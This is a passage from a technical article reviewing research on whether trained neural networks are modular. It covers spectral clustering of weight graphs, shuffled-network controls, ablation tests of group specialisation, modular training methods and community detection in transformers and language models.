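Some of the networks also had one of three common additions to training. Dropout randomly switches off neurons at each step. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares. These are the average results for MNIST, with five networks in each row:

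| Training | Pruned | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | No | 10.024 | 10.165 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| No addition | Yes | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.350 | 9.247 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 | Yes | 8.335 | 8.599 | 3 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.063 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

The pruned networks with dropout are clearly more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Even so, an n-cut of 8.350 means that about 70% of a typical group's weight leaves the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. Studying one of these groups in isolation would therefore ignore most of its connections. The 2020 version described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and that description also fits the later ones.

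Surprisingly, dropout makes the groups more distinct. Since any neuron may disappear during training, one would expect each neuron to spread its weights over many others, which should blur the groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* lists the reason for this result among its open questions.

The networks trained with L1 regularisation were far less clusterable than copies of them with shuffled weights, although their test accuracy of 98.1% was as good as that of the other networks. This may be because L1 regularisation leaves only a few large weights. In the trained network, these have to connect to one another to carry a signal from the pixels to the output. Shuffling scatters them, which can leave small groups of neurons nearly separate from the rest. Such groups would give the shuffled copies a very low n-cut, and so make them count as more clusterable. L2 regularisation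 occasionally left small groups almost disconnected in trained networks too, which brought the n-cut close to zero. When this happened, Filan and colleagues trained a new network instead, because they felt that the score didn't represent most of the network. The results for L2 therefore come from a selected set of networks.

### Convolutional networks

In convolutional networks, shuffling changes which channels each kernel connects but leaves the kernel itself unchanged. The small networks had three convolutional layers of 64 channels. After pruning, none of them was relatively clusterable on MNIST or Fashion MNIST, with any form of regularisation. Without regularisation, their average n-cut on MNIST was 10.462, compared with 10.034 for the shuffled copies. Before pruning, however, L2 regularisation had produced strongly clusterable networks. On MNIST, all five networks were relatively clusterable,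 with an average n-cut of 8.050 compared with 10.252 for the shuffled copies.

For a deeper design called VGG, trained on CIFAR-10, the result depended on dropout. With dropout and pruning, the n-cut was 6.341, compared with 7.977 for the shuffles, and all five networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. With pruning but no dropout, it was 8.133, compared with 3.603, and none of the networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles. The 2020 version had already found that MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 behaved differently from those trained on digits or clothing. Of the ten MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

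Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared each with 100 shuffled copies:

| Network | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled (mean) | Standard deviation of shuffles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 0.019 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 0.043 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.28 | 7.2% |
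| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.001 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.001 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.007 | 1.1% |

The p-value was 0.02 for Inception-V3 and 0.01 for the other five networks, so all six count as relatively clusterable. But the differences in n-cut between the networks and their shuffles are small, and statistical significance is a poor guide to their size. ResNet-34's n-cut is 57 standard deviations below that of its shuffles but less than 1% lower, because the shuffles hardly vary. ResNet-18 has the largest reduction, though its n-cut is only about two standard deviations below.

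### Why two groups show no effect

The number of groups is a choice, so Filan and colleagues repeated the MLP experiments with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups, using 320 shuffles per network. The results for 4, 7 and 10 groups agreed with those for 12. With two groups, none of the 40 networks was relatively clusterable. They conclude that their results hold as long as the number of groups isn't too small.

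The layer structure could explain why trained and shuffled networks have similar n-cuts. If the remaining weights have the same average size everywhere, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers gives an n-cut of 0.337. This cut severs 65,536 of the original 399,872 connections, and pruning every layer by the same proportion doesn't change the n-cut. The measured averages were slightly below this, at 0.312 to 0.333 for trained networks and 0.312 to 0.330 for shuffled ones. Spectral clustering probably split the networks into an early and a late half. Shuffling within layers cannot change the n-cut of such a split, because the total weight between each pair of layers stays the same.

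Depth can also lower the n-cut when a very deep network is divided into 12 groups. If a network has L pairs of neighbouring layers with equal total weight, cutting it into 12 equal slices by depth gives an n-cut of 132/L, or about 2.6 for L = 50. The low absolute n-cuts of ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 therefore need not come from training. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its architecture, which has parallel branches. The shuffled copies have the same depth and branches, so comparing a network's n-cut with theirs largely accounts for both.

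### Random labels and memorisation

Clusterability could be a side effect of training, whatever the network learns. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels, and their training accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing. Before pruning, their n-cuts were the same as those of untrained networks. After pruning, the average was 9.336 without dropout, compared with 9.326 for the shuffles, and none of the networks was relatively clusterable. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made no difference. (In the 2020 version, which used four groups, 4 of the 20 networks trained this long did beat all their shuffles, so it called that result ambiguous.)

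They then reduced the number of random images to 3,000, few enough for a network to memorise. Ten networks trained without dropout reached 100% training accuracy, and all ten were relatively clusterable, with an average n-cut of 8.746 compared with 9.154. They were about as clusterable as the networks trained on real digits. Dropout mostly prevented memorisation, and only six of the ten networks trained with it were relatively clusterable.

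The studies of node strength lacked this kind of control, which rules out weight changes alone as the cause. Longer training can't explain the result either. With 128 images per step, the memorising networks took about 2,400 steps before pruning, compared with about 9,400 for the networks that learned nothing. But the result also weakens the hope that groups correspond to meaningful parts of a task. Clusters can evidently form in networks that have only memorised examples, even though images of random pixels contain no strokes, shapes or other shared features for a group to specialise in.

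Filan and colleagues also tested whether pruning alone creates the groups, regardless of the sizes of the remaining weights. They shuffled only the non-zero weights, so that every pruned connection stayed pruned. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones but higher n-cuts than the trained networks. Both the pattern of remaining connections and the placement of large weights within it therefore contribute to the grouping.

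### Tasks with separate parts

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters arise when parts of a network compute different things independently. They created two tasks using images of two MNIST digits squeezed side by side. In the "same" task, both halves show the same digit, and the correct answer is that digit. In the "different" task, the two digits are unrelated, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and a 5 give 2. The network could solve the "different" task by using some neurons for the left half and others for the right, then combining the results.

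| Task | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same | 8.923 | 9.036 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST, different | 8.460 | 9.181 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion MNIST, same | 8.447 | 8.800 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion MNIST, different | 8.637 | 9.046 | 5 of 5 |

These figures are for pruned networks. With digits, the gap between trained and shuffled networks is much larger for the "different" task, as expected. With clothing, it is only slightly larger (0.41 compared with 0.35), and the networks for the "same" task have the lower absolute n-cut. The tasks also differ in difficulty, with test accuracy of 99% or higher for pairs of the same digit and 93–94% for pairs of different digits. A more direct test would check whether pixels from the left and right halves end up in different clusters.

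Convolutional networks received the two images in separate input channels instead of separate halves of the input. Pruned networks had slightly lower n-cuts when the images were unrelated, but none was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies.

Polynomials gave a clearer result. Each MLP received two numbers, x and y, and had to calculate 512 polynomials at once, made from the same few terms, such as x²y. It could save work by calculating each term once and combining the terms at the end. After pruning, the average n-cut was 8.009, compared with 9.301 for the shuffles, and all five networks had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. This gap is larger than on any image task where Filan and colleagues tested MLPs with ordinary starting weights and no regularisation or dropout.

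Filan and colleagues found less support for the idea that different regions handle different kinds of input. They mixed MNIST with LINES, a set of images in which the network has to count vertical white lines. If a network handled the two kinds of image in separate regions, it should be more clusterable than a network trained on either kind alone. Without dropout, the average n-cut was 8.880 for MNIST, 7.361 for LINES and 7.955 for the mixture. It was 8.26 for a second mixture, in which the first five classes contained only lines and the other five only digits. Both mixtures had n-cuts between those of the two original tasks. This comparison uses absolute n-cuts, so differences in the distribution of the weights may also affect the results.

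Together, these experiments suggest that a network may form groups when it can calculate several quantities from one input in parallel, but they provide no evidence that it reserves regions for different kinds of input. They also don't show what any particular group does, which *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) investigates using ablation.

### Limits of community detection

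An algorithm that searches for groups will return some even if the graph is random, because a few of the many possible divisions will fit accidental differences between the edges. This is a well-known problem with modularity, the score that subtracts the edge weight expected at random. Maximising it finds high-scoring communities even in graphs drawn from its own null model. Spectral clustering has the same tendency. It divides untrained MLPs into 12 groups with n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, lower than the 11 expected for random groups. A trained network's division should therefore be compared with the best division of a random graph. Filan and colleagues make this comparison by clustering every shuffled copy of the network afresh.

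Modularity also has a resolution limit, which means that it can miss small groups in a large graph. Imagine groups of five people who all know one another. The groups form a ring, with one friendship linking each group to the next. Each group has 10 internal edges, and its members' edges add up to 22 when each person's friendships are counted separately. With r groups, the graph has 11r edges, and the number expected between two neighbouring groups is:

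22 × 22 / (2 × 11r) = 22/r

The actual number of links between two neighbouring groups is 1. If there are more than 22 groups, the expected number is below 1, so merging two neighbouring groups raises the modularity. Whether the algorithm identifies a group of five friends as a community therefore depends on how many other people are in the graph. In a large neural network, the algorithm could merge a small set of neurons with a distinct job into a larger community for the same reason.

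The n-cut doesn't use modularity's formula for expected edges, but the researcher has to choose the number of groups. Spectral clustering also places every neuron in exactly one group, even if it contributes to several features.

### Training for clusterability

To encourage stronger groups than ordinary training produces, Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of L during training. A theorem in graph theory relates the k-th smallest eigenvalue to how easily a graph splits into k parts, so reducing these eigenvalues should produce separate groups. Unlike the n-cut of a clustering, an eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

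A network could also lower this penalty without becoming more modular, by using the rescaling symmetry. In the six-neuron example, suppose we multiply the incoming weights of h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, then do the opposite for h₂. If we adjust the biases to match, the network computes the same function as before. But x₁, x₂ and h₁ now form one group and h₂, y₁ and y₂ form another, each with an internal weight of 50, and the weight between the groups is only 1. The n-cut falls from 0.4 to 0.02, and the neurons are grouped differently than before.

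To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescale each hidden neuron after every training step. They scale the vector of its incoming weights and bias to length √2, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. They describe this normalisation only for the experiments with the penalty. In the other experiments, differences in scale between neurons could affect both the n-cuts and the groups.

Computing eigenvalues was slow, largely because of a coding problem that Filan and colleagues noticed too late, so they tested the penalty on small MLPs with digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The table shows averages over ten networks:

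| Penalty | Pruned | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable in both senses with little loss of accuracy. The table supports this only in part. Without pruning, accuracy didn't fall, but the n-cut was higher than in the shuffled copies, so the penalty mainly changed the distribution of the weights. With pruning, relative clusterability improved, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

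Another method needs less computation because it changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. They multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights unchanged. About 46% of the weight between hidden layers then starts out between neurons with the same tag, instead of 10%. After training and pruning on MNIST, the average n-cut was 5.750, compared with 9.200 for the shuffled networks, and accuracy didn't fall. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

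The tags are random and unrelated to the digits, yet they led to the lowest n-cuts of any MLPs trained on full-size MNIST. If the final clusters match the tags, a low n-cut may be left over from the starting weights and not reflect how the network divides up its task. Comparing the final clusters with the tags would show how much of the structure came from training.

*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) also describes pretrained models as highly unclusterable, meaning hard to divide into separate groups. This is consistent with Filan and colleagues' results, because a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies while most of its weight still crosses between groups. Golechha and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an "enmeshment loss", a penalty on interaction between clusters, and report that the clusters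 learned different and smaller circuits (the parts of a network involved in a given task) for the ten classes. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a "clusterability loss" and again reported smaller, separate circuits.

Another approach gives neurons positions in space. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) notes that brains are modular, while standard training treats all neurons in a layer as interchangeable. Its method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, penalises long connections, which favours placing neurons that work together near one another. It produced visible modules on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions from rewards, and adds methods for finding the modules and describing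 their functions.

### Clustering the weights of a transformer

The graph of raw weights suits transformers less well, because their parts communicate through a shared channel called the residual stream. This is a list of numbers that the transformer keeps at each position in a text, with 768 entries in the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. Neurons and attention heads, which move information between positions, read from this stream and add their results back to it. No weight therefore directly connects two heads in different layers, but they can still communicate if one writes in the directions that the other reads.

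Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculates the strength of such connections from the weights. If the matrix W describes what one component writes and R what a later one reads, their coupling coefficient is:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and for two single neurons it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the writing and reading directions. Multiplying either matrix by a constant leaves C unchanged, so rescaling a component cannot create or remove a connection, unlike in the graph Filan and colleagues use.

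The average C² of randomly rotated components, 1/768 in this model, is a poor threshold because training moves so many pairs away from it. Averaged over the three ways one head can influence another, 47% of pairs were at least two standard deviations above it. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same type and distance between layers, and kept the outliers. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections among the 144 heads.

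Wang divided this graph with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups and merges groups as long as modularity rises. This gave five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers, and the result was stable across ten random seeds. Maximizing modularity also finds communities in random graphs, and stability alone doesn't show that these five are different. One could test this by rewiring the graph while keeping the number of connections at each distance, then comparing the modularity of the two graphs.

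One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which help it continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Ablating the community removed 94.7% of this ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. This is much stronger evidence of function than an n-cut. But ablating the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%, so they account for much of the difference from random heads. A stricter control would ablate these five together with 25 random heads. Wang chose this community because its function was already known and did not test what the other four communities do.

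Wang's map contains no input data, so it shows which connections the weights allow but not which ones the model uses on a given text. Some of these connections do appear in the model's activity. When Wang ran GPT-2 on ordinary text, pairs of neurons with a coupling of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds its graph from data instead. It estimates which neurons contribute to a model's prediction on each prompt, connects neurons that repeatedly contribute together, and divides the graph with the Leiden algorithm, a refinement of Louvain. One resulting community has six neurons and affects when the model writes "an". A group this small would be hard to find by dividing a whole weight graph into five or 12 parts.

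## Whether connected groups do separate jobs

Spectral clustering finds groups of strongly connected neurons, but strong connections don't guarantee that a group does one thing. Hod, Filan and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. Checking whether a group carries out an understandable part of the task takes human judgement, so they measured two substitutes. A group is important if the network performs worse without it, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. A group that did one necessary sub-task that no other group did would be both important and coherent.

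### Measuring importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues divided small networks into 16 groups and ImageNet networks into 32, then split each group by layer. They produced four sets of groups per network by basing the graph's edges on either absolute weights or correlations between pre-activations, and by clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time.

To measure importance, they set all weights into and out of a group to zero and recorded the drop in test accuracy. They used the same ablation to measure coherence by the class range, which is the drop for the worst-affected class minus the drop for the least-affected one. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on sevens and 2 on ones, the class range is 28.

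Two further measures of coherence use feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image until it activates chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Hod and colleagues maximised the sum of the absolute pre-activations in a group. A high final sum suggests that the neurons respond to related features, since one image can drive them all. The second measure is the entropy of the network's output on that image, which is low when the network assigns most of the probability to one class.

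The image score depends on the scale of the weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by a factor of 10 doesn't change the effect of ablation, but it makes the neuron count ten times as much in the sum. A group may therefore score highly just because its neurons have large incoming weights.

### What the random groups control for

Hod and colleagues compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This rules out the group's size and the layer's sensitivity as explanations for a large drop in accuracy. But clustering could still have gathered the layer's most influential neurons, and removing those would do unusual damage even if their functions had nothing in common. A comparison with random groups whose neurons do similar damage when removed individually would test this.

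To combine the comparisons, Hod and colleagues converted each group's rank among its random counterparts into a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, with low numbers for the most important or coherent groups. They then averaged the logarithms over all n groups:

F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

A group that beats all 19 random groups has p = 0.025 and contributes 3.69 to the average, while one that loses to all of them has p = 0.975 and contributes 0.03. If the clustering were no better than random selection, F would be about 0.98. If half the groups beat all their random counterparts and the other half lost to all of theirs, F would be 1.86. A high F therefore shows that unusually many groups stand out, but the typical group may be unremarkable.

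A second statistic describes the typical group by averaging 2x/(x + μ) across groups, where x is a group's damage score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A group that matches the random mean gets 1. The formula can never exceed 2, so a group with ten times the mean score gets 1.82, a group with a score of zero gets 0, and the two average 0.91. Random groups would also average less than 1. If half of them scored zero and the rest scored twice the mean, their average would be 0.67. Values slightly below 1 are therefore weak evidence that the groups found by clustering are less important than random ones.

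### Where the groups beat random ones

These are the results for groups found by clustering the weights of the whole network:

| Network | Importance, F | Importance, typical group | Class range, F | Image score, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
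| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | not reported |

Each measure had 20 tests, one for each combination of five networks and four ways of grouping. VGG-19 replaced ResNet-18 in the tests of the image score and the entropy. For importance, F was significantly above chance in 19 tests, but the typical group was clearly more important than random groups in only five, four of which involved VGG-16. For the image score, F was significant in 15 tests, but never in the small convolutional network.

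The groups rarely specialised in particular classes. F was significant for the class range in two tests, both on the CIFAR-10 network, and for the entropy in four. In VGG-16, removing a group spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random neurons did. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups tend to carry out coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to one class. This is plausible because many classes can share a detector for an edge or a texture. But the measures can't identify the sub-tasks, and Hod and colleagues recommend using them to choose which groups to study further.

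They also found no clear overall difference between groups based on weights and groups based on correlations. This is one of the better results for the weight graph, since only the correlations use data. However, weight-based groups did better on importance in the MLPs and VGG-16, while correlation-based groups had much higher image scores in the CIFAR-10 network (2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00).

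The clearest match between groups and parts of a task comes from a small demonstration by Hod and colleagues, who used Filan and colleagues' task of adding two digits shown side by side. They made a picture of each first-layer group from the correlations between its neurons and the pixels. Almost every group correlated more strongly with one half of the image than the other, and the difference was larger than for random groups. The demonstration covers only the first layer, where neurons receive the pixels directly, and a task with an obvious division.

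### Copies and outliers

Redundant neurons could make a group look both important and coherent even if groups don't do separate jobs. Suppose five neurons in a layer all detect the same stroke. Removing a group made up of these five leaves the network unable to detect the stroke, while removing five random neurons usually leaves some copies in place, so the group passes the test for importance. It also passes the test for coherence, because one image excites all five neurons.

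Hod and colleagues reply first that correlation-based clustering should find copies more easily, yet its groups were not reliably more important or coherent. Second, they trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or L2 regularisation. Leaving these out should reduce redundancy, but they still found important groups. This second reply is rather weak for weight-based groups, where F for importance was 1.27 when they clustered the whole network and 0.94, no better than chance, when they clustered layer by layer.

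Setting neurons to zero can also mislead, because it can push a network's activations outside their normal range and cause damage unrelated to the neurons' function (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025). The paper suggests that a "language network" other researchers identified in language models may consist of neurons with outlier activations. Comparing with random groups of neurons is unlikely to reveal this error, because those groups seldom contain the outliers. Replacing each activation with its average over many inputs is a less disruptive test.

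### Grouping by input and grouping by output

Two neurons can belong together because they respond to the same inputs or because they affect the same outputs. Suppose hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ take input from the left half of an image, and h₃ and h₄ from the right half. The output y₁ depends on h₁ and h₃, and y₂ depends on h₂ and h₄. Then h₁ belongs with h₂ if we group neurons by their inputs, but with h₃ if we group them by the outputs they affect.

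The weight graph can't determine whether to group the hidden neurons by input or by output. If each half of the image is one node and all eight weights are 1, the graph is a ring of eight nodes. Cutting it into two groups of four gives an n-cut of 0.5 whether h₁ stays with h₂ or with h₃. Rescaling all hidden neurons by a factor of 10 lowers the n-cut to 0.01 for the grouping by input and raises it to 0.99 for the grouping by output. Rescaling by a factor of 1/10 instead swaps these two values.

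Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether the two kinds of grouping agree in trained networks. They scored the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in four ways, averaging over test images:

| Based on | Measure | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Covariance of activations | their activations vary together from image to image |
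| Input | Sensitivity to pixels | the same small changes to an image affect both |
| Output | Sensitivity of the outputs | small changes to either neuron move the ten outputs in the same way |
| Output | Second derivative of the error | the effect of one neuron on the error depends on the activity of the other |

All four scores use absolute values, so neurons with exactly opposite behaviour count as similar. Lange and colleagues also computed a normalised version of each score, which removes the effect of rescaling, much like turning a covariance into a correlation. For each of the eight versions, they divided the layer into groups so that modularity was highest.

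Lange and colleagues trained 270 MLPs on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Measures based on input mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belonged together, as did measures based on output, but there was little agreement between the two families. The paper shows the level of agreement in a heat map, where 0 means unrelated groupings and 1 means identical ones, and doesn't give a single overall figure. The two families also disagreed in 500 untrained networks, and training slightly reduced the disagreement, so networks don't learn it. Lange and colleagues caution that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution, in which case there would be no true modules for the two families to agree on.

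Hod and colleagues' results may be mixed partly because feature visualisation tests what activates a group, while ablation tests what the group affects. In the small convolutional networks, groups were often unusually important but never had significantly high image scores.

In Lange and colleagues' experiments, dropout raised modularity more than L1 or L2 regularisation did, while the number of groups hardly changed. They had expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. They concluded that it turns the neurons within a group into near-copies of each other, and suggested that this may also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, the groups in the most clusterable of those MLPs may exist more because their neurons duplicate each other than because the groups do separate jobs.

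### Networks with built-in modules

Building the modules and varying how separate they are tests the link between wiring and function more directly. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, connected two recurrent modules and gave each an image of a different digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could specialise in its own digit because it needed only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit was odd.

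Inside a module, every neuron had a connection to every other. Between modules, only a fraction p of the possible connections existed. The modularity of this graph is:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The measure of how separate the modules are ranges from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for complete separation. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from one module's activity, they ablated a module and recorded how much worse the network recognised each digit, and they checked whether a module's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. They rescaled each score so that 0 means no better than a baseline and 1 means perfect. A module's specialisation is its score for one digit minus its score for the other. For example, suppose a classifier reads a module's own digit with 90% accuracy and the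 other digit with 50%, and guessing gives 10%. The rescaled scores are then 0.89 and 0.44, and the specialisation is about 0.44.

With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. At Q = 0.4, about 69 of the 625 possible connections remain in each direction. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used 100 neurons per module and partly different measures. Two of its three measures started to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, and the third rose substantially only from about 0.4. At Q = 0.49, modules of this size still have about 100 connections in each direction, far more than a module needs to pass on one bit.

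Ordinary trained networks are much less separated than this. At Q = 0.4, 10% of all connections cross between the two modules, and at Q = 0.49 only 1% do. In the pruned MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout, about 70% of a typical group's weight led out of the group. The gap is very wide, although the figures aren't strictly comparable, because random assignment would put about 92% of a group's weight outside it with 12 groups and 50% with two.

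### Resources, tasks and time

Béna and Goodman also found more specialisation when the modules were small or had few connections between them. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of connections. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was lower overall and depended mainly on module size, because the modules specialised only when a single module was too small to recognise both digits.

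The modules also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, so that one digit revealed a lot about the other. They specialised more when each received letters from a different part of the alphabet. The output stage affected specialisation as well. When the modules had separate outputs that competed to determine the answer, one module often produced most of the answers and so needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that one module producing the answer while the other supplies context could itself count as a division of labour, but their measures don't detect it.

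Specialisation also changed while the network was running. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to exchange information. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared started to specialise in the other digit. The weights did not change during the run, so no measure of the weight graph could have shown these changes.

Separate wiring is reasonable evidence of specialisation only when very few connections cross between the groups, each group receives its own input, the parts of the task vary independently, and the network has little spare capacity. An ordinary image classifier doesn't meet all these conditions, because it has one shared input and usually plenty of capacity. Even when the conditions hold, researchers need to confirm specialisation by ablation, removing each group in turn and checking that each removal harms a different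 part of the task. Béna and Goodman add that removing one part at a time can still give a biased picture of what causes what.

### Starting from the function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, reversed the procedure by choosing a sub-task first and then searching for the weights it needs. They froze the trained network and gave each weight an initial probability of 0.9 of staying in it. They then trained only these probabilities, rewarding good performance on the sub-task and penalising every weight that stayed. This produced a mask that keeps or deletes each weight but can't change its size. Inverting the mask gives an ablation test, because it deletes the weights the sub-task needs.

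One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Another network had to calculate two separate sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. Since both are additions, it could have used the same weights for both. The table shows the accuracy after deleting the weights for one sum, for a feedforward network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

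| Network | Deleted weights | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Both networks had learned addition twice, with a separate set of weights for each sum. Each set is necessary for its own sum and almost irrelevant to the other, so even a successful ablation doesn't prove that two groups of weights do different kinds of calculation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether a network shares weights depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the calculations are. Groups in a weight graph may likewise reflect separate inputs and outputs instead of different computations.

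In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels in a different order. The tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of free ones, so spare capacity seems to have encouraged duplication. It also weakened specialisation in Béna and Goodman's modules, where each had enough capacity to learn both digits.

Masks also revealed class-specific structure, of which Hod and colleagues found little. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on all classes except one, leaving the output layer's weights for that class in place. Accuracy fell sharply on the omitted class but only slightly on the others. When the omitted class was aeroplanes, the network mistook them for birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Hod and colleagues grouped whole neurons. One neuron can serve several classes through different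 weights, so a division between weights may not show up in any grouping of neurons.

Training a mask is itself a form of learning, and it can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a random network. A mask may therefore partly create the function it is used to locate. To guard against this, Béna and Goodman (2021) checked that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

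### Specialisation in language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) also started from tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they wrote pairs of almost identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate a neuron's influence, they took the difference in its activation between the two prompts and multiplied it by the effect of a small change in that activation on the model's preference between the two answers. They selected the 0.1% of neurons with the most influence on each task.

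On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. Random sets of this size would share about 0.1% at most, so the domains are far from completely separate. Han and colleagues then gave the selected neurons the activations they have on the alternative prompt, which avoids the unusual values that zeroing can cause, and tested the model on other tasks:

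| Neurons selected for | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could produce some of the overlap. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the division between language and reasoning but not the divisions among the three kinds of reasoning.

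This is strong evidence of functional specialisation, but it doesn't test whether strongly connected neurons specialise, because Han and colleagues selected neurons by task, not by their connections. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* doesn't derive its communities from connections either. Wang's ablation of a community of attention heads in GPT-2 is a closer test because the weights determined the communities, but it covered only one community with a known function. A fuller test would divide a large model's weight graph into communities and check whether the neurons for one domain fall into the same community more often than random neurons from the same layers.

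## Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

Counting motifs requires choosing a threshold for deleting weak edges, and spectral clustering requires choosing the number of groups. Neural persistence avoids both choices by tracking how a layer's neurons join together as the threshold falls from the largest weight to zero. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a measure of a network's structural complexity that needs no input data.

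Neural persistence comes from persistent homology, a technique in topology for describing the shape of data. The technique varies a scale and records the scales at which features such as separate pieces and loops appear and disappear. Features that last over a wide range of scales usually count as structure, and short-lived ones as noise. Rieck and colleagues use only the separate pieces.

### From a layer to a number

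The calculation has four steps:

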